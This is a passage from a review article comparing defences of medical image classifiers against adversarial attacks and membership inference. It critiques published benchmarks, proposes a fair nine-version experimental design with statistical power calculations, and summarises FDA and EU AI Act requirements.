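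| MPAdvT | 29.8% | 27.0% | 43.7% |
| HAT | 1.7% | 27.5% | 43.9% |

Adversarial training clearly helped, but the ranking of the methods depended on the network. HAT came last with ResNet-18 and first with the other two networks, and the same happened on skin lesions. Only 240 retinal photographs were left for testing, so chance alone could move a score of about 42% by six points either way, and the five methods' scores on Wide-ResNet were practically tied. The difference between 1.7% and 36.7% with ResNet-18 is far too large to be due to chance.

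Dong and colleagues conclude that PGD-AT and MART are more robust than TRADES and HAT for medical classification, but their results for the other two networks do not support such a general conclusion. A study that used only one network could have recommended or rejected HAT, depending on the network.

The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. When ResNet-18 only had to detect whether retinopathy was present, MART had the lowest accuracy of the five methods under AutoAttack at 1/255 (54.6%) and the highest at 8/255 (49.2%). But it classified only 55.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, little better than random guessing. Robust accuracy means little unless the model can also diagnose unaltered images, because no attack can change the output of a model that gives every patient the same answer.

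The benefit of adversarial training was clearer for segmentation. A PGD attack at 8/255 lowered an ordinary network's Dice score for skin lesions from 0.88 to 0.26. An adversarially trained network scored 0.87 on unaltered images and 0.70 under the same kind of attack.

The white-box tests were adaptive in a basic sense. Adversarial training changes the model's parameters instead of adding a separate filter or detector, so an attack on the trained model also targets the defence. The researchers did not design a new attack for each training method.

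One study was too optimistic in concluding that its model's robustness "generalizes effectively" to new datasets. It used three adversarial training methods to adapt a model that links X-rays with text, then tested it on three X-ray collections that the model had not trained on. On PadChest, which covers 192 conditions, the AUC under attack was between 0.48 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. On ChestX-ray14 it was no higher than 0.54. The model remained clearly better than guessing only on CheXpert, where the AUC was about 0.69.

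### A benchmark of skin lesion classifiers

Neethunath and colleagues tested a single defence, PGD-based adversarial training, on five network architectures. They trained the models to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using 2,637 photographs for training and 660 for testing. Without the defence, the models correctly classified 85% to 90% of unaltered photographs. Under the strongest test, their accuracy fell below 1% for four of them and to 12.7% for ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows ideas from transformers.

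They call that test AutoAttack, the "gold standard", but ran only two of its four attacks. This is partly justified, because one of the other two needs modification for a model with only two diagnoses. The table gives the results after adversarial training, all at a budget of 4/255.

| Network | AUC, unaltered | Accuracy, unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Shortened AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.45 | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
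| DenseNet-121 | 0.67 | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.89 | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 0.39 | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.92 | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

Neethunath and colleagues conclude that a network's design largely determines how well adversarial training can protect it. ConvNeXt did far better than the others, but the results suggest that something went wrong with at least three of the models.

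ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B2 were all more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered photographs. An attack should not help the model, because the attacker could always have left the image alone. The models may have learned to recognise the perturbation. FGSM calculates it from the correct diagnosis, so its pattern can reveal the answer. Alternatively, the software may have processed clean and attacked images differently.

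Two of the models, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2, also did worse than chance on unaltered photographs. Their AUCs were below 0.5, so they ranked malignant lesions below benign ones more often than not. EfficientNet-B2 was right less often than a model that called every lesion benign, which would score about 55% if the test photographs had the same mix as the full dataset. The table may therefore show which networks trained successfully with these settings rather than which designs can be made robust.

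The researchers acknowledge that they trained each network only once, used one dataset and tested one defence. They say they did not repeat the training because it required a lot of computing power.

### Two benchmarks, one network, different answers

Neethunath and colleagues write that no one had systematically compared network designs on a realistic medical task with a standard set of strong attacks. Dong and colleagues had already tested three networks with AutoAttack, on skin lesions as well as retinas. Both teams applied PGD-based adversarial training to MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, and got very different results on skin lesions:

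| | Dong and colleagues | Neethunath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 3 | 2 |
| Budget in training | 8/255 | 2/255 |
| Budget in the test | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Attacks | AutoAttack | Two of its four attacks |
| Accuracy, unaltered | 50.6% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy, attacked | 23.2% | 0.2% |

The test by Dong and colleagues was harder in every respect listed, with an extra diagnosis, twice the budget and more attacks, yet their model did much better under attack. This is probably because they trained it on attacks as strong as those in the test, while Neethunath and colleagues trained theirs on weaker ones. The teams also used different photographs, optimisers and numbers of passes through the data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. It still casts doubt on the claim that networks like MobileNetV2 are exceptionally hard to defend. Neither model would be fit for use,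 since even the better one misclassified more than three-quarters of the attacked photographs.

### Obstacles that researchers have documented

Dong and colleagues list nine studies of preprocessing, which between them used eight different combinations of attacks. Seven studies dealt with classification and two with segmentation, on images that included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, retinas and skin lesions. No statistical method can rank the defences fairly from these results, because the difficulty of the test changes along with the defence.

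Attack budgets and performance measures also vary. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN Based Medical Diagnostics* reports an AUC of 0.919 for a new X-ray defence, compared with 0.700 for adversarial training, under what it calls a strong attack with a budget of 0.006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, less than a fifth of the largest budget in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues. *Enhancing resilience against adversarial attacks in medical imaging using advanced feature transformation* reports a "performance retention rate" above 90% on chest X-rays. If this means the share of the original accuracy kept under attack, a fall from 95% to 86% and a fall from 60% to 55% would both give a rate above 90%.

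Because their computing budget was limited, Dong and colleagues used only 10,000 of the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14 and 2,750 of the 21,165 in a COVID-19 collection. Attacking the retinal photographs took 0.6 seconds with FGSM, 23 seconds with PGD and 739 seconds with AutoAttack, with the model run once at each step. If the system voted over 100 noisy copies and the attack had to run the model on all of them, AutoAttack would take roughly 20 hours. With the 10,000 copies that MedRDF uses, it would take about 85 days, unless the tester found a shortcut.

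Levy and colleagues could not obtain the code for one of the five defences they attacked, so they had to test its idea on a different network. A reviewer who rebuilds a method from its description cannot be sure whether a poor result is due to the defence or the reconstruction. Dong and colleagues have published the code for their benchmark, so other researchers could add defences to it.

Javed and colleagues note that medical datasets are usually smaller and harder to obtain than collections of everyday photographs, because of privacy rules and the need for expert labels. Neethunath and colleagues add that results are hard to reproduce without large, standard sets of authentic and attacked medical images. These shortages are a serious obstacle to testing defences on rare diseases or across hospitals, but a basic comparison is still possible, since both detailed benchmarks used public images.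 The private-training experiments by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues and the voting tests by Xu and colleagues also used chest X-rays, so researchers could at least test several defences on the same type of image.

Standard robustness tests usually assume one correct answer per image. Javed and colleagues report that Ghamizi and colleagues found this assumption unsuitable for chest X-rays, because a patient can have several diseases at once and the people who label the images can disagree. An attack that adds a false finding but leaves a true one in place might count as a complete success under one scoring rule and a partial success under another.

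### Other likely reasons for the gap

Other explanations are plausible, but none of the reviews tests them. A narrative review surveys a field, which doesn't require running any code. Rerunning even a few of the defences would be a separate research project. Journals also accept reviews without such experiments, so authors have little reason to add them.

Reviews may also omit some of these defences because different research communities study them. Medical reviews of evasion attacks mostly classify defences by how they resist altered images, while Mohammadi and colleagues organise their review around privacy methods. Uncertainty estimation has its own literature, much of it about ordinary errors rather than attacks. A reviewer who uses the standard categories from any one of these fields will leave out at least one of the three approaches.

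The hardest problem in comparing the defences is that they address different harms, so no single score could rank them even with shared data, free code and unlimited computing power. In Wiedeman and Wang's electrocardiogram experiment, the adversarially trained ensemble gave more correct answers under attack, but the ensemble designed to make its members disagree flagged a larger share of its errors.

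Applied to 1,000 attacked recordings, their average rates give:

| Ensemble | Right answers | Errors flagged for a clinician | Errors nobody flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 533 | 106 | 361 |
| Designed to disagree | 56 | 645 | 299 |

Adversarial training has much higher robust accuracy. With the other ensemble, slightly fewer wrong diagnoses go unflagged, but clinicians must correct about six times as many flagged errors. A hospital with plenty of cardiologists might prefer that ensemble, but it might not suit a hospital that bought the system because it had too few.

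Including private training in the comparison would require a measure of privacy, on which neither ensemble can be scored, and there is no accepted way to weigh patients' privacy against correct answers or unflagged errors. When a review calls all of these properties "robustness", as Javed and colleagues do, it hides the choice between them.

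## What would a fair comparison require?

A fair comparison would test every defence on the same patients and the same network, give the attackers equal resources, and report each kind of harm separately. Even the recent *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026), which compares seven medical defences, lacks several basic controls and does not cover input cleaning, deferral or private training.

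### One system in nine versions

Suppose researchers use ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They set aside 2,000 patients for testing, half of them with effusion, and 4,000 for setting thresholds. They train on the other 24,805. Software extracted the labels from written reports, so radiologists should check the labels of the test images.

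Each patient contributes one X-ray. This discards almost three-quarters of the images, but it makes the test cases independent and means a privacy guarantee for one image also covers the patient. It also prevents any patient from appearing in both the training and test sets, so the network can't score well by recognising the person instead of the disease.

The researchers then build nine versions of the system:

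| Training | Cleans the X-ray first | Defers uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No |
| Ordinary | Yes | No |
| Ordinary | No | Yes |
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes |
| Private | No | No |
| Private | Yes | No |
| Private | No | Yes |
| Private | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial (baseline) | No | No |

Private training uses DP-SGD with ε = 1. The researchers clean the input images with a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs, which adds nothing to the privacy budget. Every version averages 20 runs with dropout switched on, so deferral changes only which cases a clinician reads.

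Cleaning and deferral are both applied to a network that has already been trained, so the first eight versions need only two kinds of training. The baseline adds a third, and with five random seeds for each kind, the researchers train 15 networks. A network trained on cleaned images might do better, but testing that would require more versions.

The first eight rows form a factorial design, which includes every combination of the three defences. The following invented figures for robust accuracy show why the combinations matter:

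| | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 10% | 15% |
| Cleaning | 40% | 30% |

Used alone, cleaning adds 30 points and private training adds 5, so a developer might expect using both to raise the result from 10% to 45%. The actual result is 30%, because cleaning helps the privately trained network only half as much. Testing each defence separately would not reveal this.

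One simple rule is that two defences work together if they act at different stages, such as during and after training. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) checked this rule against eight combinations from earlier research and 30 tested for the paper. The rule's balanced accuracy was 40% on the first group and 36% on the second, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's own method, which looks for specific reasons one defence might undo another, scored 90% and 86%. Private training acts at a different stage from cleaning and deferral, but that is little reason to assume it combines well with them.

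### What to fix and what to tune

All nine versions should use the same architecture, such as DenseNet-121, and the same starting parameters and image size. DP-SGD does not work with batch normalisation, so every version, including those without private training, needs group normalisation. Otherwise, the experiment would also be comparing normalisation methods.

The researchers should also train the same layers in every version. LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, can improve private models, but it may also affect robustness. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) found that segmentation models adapted with LoRA lost nearly twice as much performance on degraded images as fully retrained ones. If only the private versions used LoRA, the researchers couldn't tell whether LoRA or private training had caused a difference in robustness.

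The undefended version is just as important, because it shows how much accuracy each defence loses. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated this loss for 186 adversarially trained models of everyday photographs. On unaltered images, they were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or similar design, depending on the dataset and type of attack. But Bunzel found published scores for ordinary models with exactly the same architecture in only 90 cases, and used a related design for another 94. Training an undefended network alongside the defended ones avoids this problem.

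Some settings have to differ between methods, because a learning rate that suits ordinary training may ruin private training. A fair comparison would therefore give each method the same number of tuning attempts, perhaps 30, and choose the best attempt by the same rule. In Bu and Zhang's experiments, private models with the same ε either largely withstood an attack or almost always failed, depending on that rule. The researchers should tune all the methods on a different public X-ray collection, so that the private versions use none of their privacy budget on tuning.

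Each version of the system needs its own adaptive attack, because an attack designed for one defence is a weak test of another. The attack should preferably come from a team that did not build the defence. The attacker's knowledge, perturbation budget, computing time and working hours must be the same for every version. An attack on a version with deferral succeeds only if the system gives a wrong answer and does not refer the case.

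Equal computing time may be hard to arrange for diffusion cleaning. At the 1.08 seconds per image that Nguyen and colleagues reported for photographs, a 40-step attack on 2,000 X-rays would take 24 hours for the cleaning alone. Averaging each step over ten random draws would take ten days, and calculating the gradients would take longer still. The researchers should therefore base the time limit on the slowest defence, or a slow defence will look robust because the attack ran out of time.

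### Six outcomes instead of one score

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Clean and robust accuracy | Share of correct answers on unaltered X-rays and at each attack budget |
| Sensitivity | Share of effusions found, using a threshold that gives 90% specificity on unaltered X-rays |
| Errors left after deferral | Wrong answers that no clinician reviews, when the system refers 10% of unaltered X-rays |
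| Membership inference | Share of training patients identified at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% |
| Subgroup gaps | The results above by age and sex, including those of the worst-off group |
| Running cost | Training time, seconds per X-ray and clinicians' time |

Accuracy alone can mislead. If 10% of a hospital's patients have an effusion, a system that never reports one is 90% accurate, even under attack. Measuring sensitivity at a fixed specificity exposes this failure. Researchers should set the threshold on unaltered images and keep it fixed during the attack, because a hospital would not know when to change it.

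The referral rate also needs to be measured on unaltered images, because attacks are rare and ordinary patients determine how much work a deferral rule creates. Two simpler rules are useful baselines for dropout. One refers 10% of patients at random, and the other refers the 10% whose ordinary probabilities are closest to the threshold. The hospital doesn't need dropout if it does no better than the second rule.

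The result of a privacy test can depend on the strength of the attack. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested two forms of a membership inference attack on a deliberately overfitted network. At a 1% false positive rate, the weaker form identified 0.83% of the training records, no better than guessing, while the stronger form identified 2.7%. The stronger form requires many extra training runs, as in the study by Knolle and colleagues. Cleaning and deferral leave the network's parameters unchanged, so if the attacker has the network itself, a comparison needs these runs only for ordinary, private and adversarial training.

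If each extra model trains on a random half of the training patients, about 12,400 are left out. A false positive rate of 0.1% is then about 12 of those patients, too few for a precise estimate, while 1% is about 124.

Combining the outcomes into one score would make the ranking depend on the weights. Suppose two systems have these invented scores, each out of 100:

| System | Robust accuracy | Errors flagged | Privacy | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on robust accuracy |
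|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 70 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Private training with deferral | 15 | 45 | 75 | 45 | 37.5 |

The private system ranks higher if all outcomes have equal weight, and lower if robust accuracy counts for half. A hospital that publishes its model might reasonably choose the first set of weights, and one that allows no outside queries might choose the second. Bunzel likewise reports accuracy lost and robustness gained as separate figures. Researchers can still reject a system without weighting the outcomes if another does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

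### How many patients?

Every version reads X-rays from the same patients, so the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test, which *TRIAGE* describes as suitable for two classifiers evaluated on the same dataset, uses only the cases where one is right and the other wrong. Let d be the share of such cases and Δ the difference in accuracy. The number of patients needed is

n = ((1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²)) / Δ)².

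This is the formula in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, with values for a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test will detect a real difference of the stated size.

Suppose only the first defence is right on 10% of attacked cases, and only the second on 5%. Then d is 0.15, Δ is 0.05, and n is 469. The researchers would expect only the first defence to be right on about 47 patients, and only the second on about 23. If they tested the defences on separate groups instead, and the accuracies were 65% and 60%, each group would need about 1,470 patients.

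The number of diseased patients needed depends heavily on how often the defences disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a range for this disagreement. For tests with sensitivities of 80% and 85%, the share of diseased patients on whom they disagree runs from 5%, when the better test catches everyone the other does, to 29%, when their mistakes are unrelated. By the formula above, the number needed runs from 155 to about 910. A small pilot study could narrow this range.

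Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the disease. If 10% of the test patients had an effusion, the test set would need 4,690 patients to include 469 with one. The test set here therefore contains equal numbers of patients with and without effusion, although accuracy measured on it will differ from accuracy in a hospital.

Making several comparisons requires a stricter significance threshold, because each one adds another chance of a false positive. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, which compared four models in six pairs, divided the 5% level by six. Nine versions make 36 pairs, and dividing by 36 replaces 1.96 in the formula with about 3.20. This raises n to 976, just under the 1,000 test patients with effusion. Subgroups would still be too small to reveal small differences. With 100 patients and 15% disagreement, even an uncorrected test could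 reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more.

McNemar's test can show that two trained networks differ, but another training run might reverse the result. The researchers should therefore repeat each comparison for all five seeds. If one defence led another by 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 points across the seeds, the average lead would be 5, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 7. Leads of 12, 9, 5, 1 and −2 would also average 5, but the interval would run from −2 to 12, so it would remain uncertain which defence was better.

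Medical imaging research rarely meets these standards. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference. Only 13% of the classification papers tested for statistical significance. For 86% of the classification papers, the researchers estimated more than a 5% chance that the winning method was no better than the runner-up. The median test set had 500 images. That is enough for the five-point example above, but they calculated that supporting a typical one-point gain would take at least eight times as many.

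### How close does Robust-MAIL come?

Dhar and colleagues designed MAIL, a network that combines several types of medical image. Robust-MAIL replaces some of MAIL's learned filters with random ones, adds noise to the weights that determine which features matter most, and trains on attacked images.

The researchers built six earlier defences into MAIL and compared all seven on six datasets. This is a strength because the host network, images and attacks were the same throughout. The table gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255. The first three test-set sizes are approximate because they come from the stated 10% share of each dataset.

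| Images | Test images | Robust-MAIL | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 1,000 | 65.6% | 60.8% |
| Chest X-rays (tuberculosis) | 420 | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| Mammograms | 1,020 | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Bowel tissue | 7,180 | 45.7% | 43.4% |
| Abdominal CT slices | 17,778 | 44.2% | 42.3% |
| Blood cells (leukaemia) | 2,586 | 84.4% | 82.3% |

Robust-MAIL had the highest accuracy in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset and attack. In further tests on skin lesions and chest X-rays, it remained the most accurate when PGD ran for up to 100 steps. Such consistent results are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study design does not rule out other explanations.

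The most serious doubt is whether the attacks were strong enough. Robust-MAIL draws new random filters and noise after the attacker has finished, and Dhar and colleagues attribute some of its protection to the difference between these draws and the ones the attacker used. An informed attacker would average over many draws, but the paper reports no such attack. The stated PGD step, which may be a misprint, is 10/255, more than twice the maximum perturbation. Each step of that size would push almost every pixel to one end of its permitted range, preventing fine adjustments.

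The AutoAttack results are easy to misread because the researchers ran the attack on a different network and transferred the images. AutoAttack normally attacks the target directly and should do at least as much damage as PGD. Here, all seven defences scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD on every dataset. The paper's headline gain of 9.34 points matches one of these transferred results. Under PGD, the largest gain was 4.8 points in the main comparison and 6.72 in the tests with 100 steps.

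The paper's tables also omit accuracy on unaltered images for all the defended networks. Undefended MAIL scored at least 99.4% on unaltered skin photographs, and Robust-MAIL's defences could have lowered that figure a little or a great deal. The tables also have no row for MAIL with ordinary adversarial training and no added randomness. When the new components were removed in one test, accuracy under attack fell to zero on skin lesions, which suggests that the network tested had no adversarial training. The benefit of the randomness itself therefore remains unclear.

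Dhar and colleagues report no repeated training runs or confidence intervals and do not say whether they split the data by patient. A mammography examination usually includes two views of each breast, so a random split by image can put one view of a breast in training and the other in testing.

On the tuberculosis X-rays, the lead of 4.3 points is 18 images out of 420. This difference would be statistically significant under McNemar's test if the two defences disagreed on 84 images or fewer, but their error rates allow up to 98 disagreements. Determining whether the lead is significant would therefore require publishing each defence's answer for each image, not just the totals.

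### Why medicine has no RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of models by how well they withstand attack. Developers submit a trained model and a public paper, and the organisers run AutoAttack on the model themselves. If the black-box part of the attack does noticeably better than the rest, the software warns that the score may be too high. One model's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and a simple follow-up attack reduced it to 7.4%.

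RobustBench covers only everyday photographs, and its rules would exclude many of the defences in this comparison. It excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that give random answers, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each image. The first rule excludes bit-depth reduction, and the second excludes diffusion cleaning and Monte Carlo dropout. Croce and colleagues defend the rules by arguing that no standard attack tests such defences reliably. A medical version of RobustBench could therefore rank adversarial and private training, but it would need hand-designed attacks for most of the other defences.

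A fair comparison would also need to report how many patients each model defers to clinicians. In the same study, most adversarially trained models were underconfident, with an average calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary model. The same confidence threshold would therefore defer very different numbers of patients depending on the model.

Medical researchers have made partial attempts at such a comparison. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) compared methods on chest X-rays and concluded that they performed poorly with many attack steps and large perturbations. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested small networks on seven datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. It used only FGSM and short PGD attacks, and it did not compare subgroups, partly because the images lack the necessary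 patient information.

Other recent benchmarks cover accidental damage instead of attacks. *MedFM-Robust* applies 40 kinds of image degradation across eight types of imaging, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes standard corruptions for MedMNIST. This is a sensible priority because hospitals encounter blur and noise far more often than they encounter attackers, but average performance on random damage is a poor guide to performance under the worst change an attacker could find.

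Waheed and colleagues' AMULET comes closest to the software that the nine-version experiment needs. It can run PGD, adversarial training, DP-SGD and membership inference on the same model, which none of the 11 earlier libraries they surveyed was designed to do. It has no medical images, image cleaning or deferral, but researchers can add new datasets and defences.

Two further obstacles are probably specific to medicine. RobustBench limits how much an image can be altered so that it keeps its true label, but in a scan a few faint pixels can be the only sign of disease, so each task may need a different limit. Submitting a trained model is also riskier when its parameters could reveal patients' records, though using only public datasets would largely avoid this risk.

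### What regulators ask for

US and EU rules direct manufacturers to consider attacks on AI, but neither sets a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum ε. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that clinical validation and regulation rarely require adversarial testing.

In its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers for a threat model, a security risk assessment and the results of security tests, including penetration tests. These cover the whole device, and the guidance prescribes no particular test for adversarial examples. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists model evasion, data poisoning and data leakage among the threats to consider. FDA guidance is not binding, but US law requires cybersecurity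 information for many connected devices.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples, poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under medical device law.

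The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. The consolidated law gives the date in force. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which would define "appropriate" more precisely.
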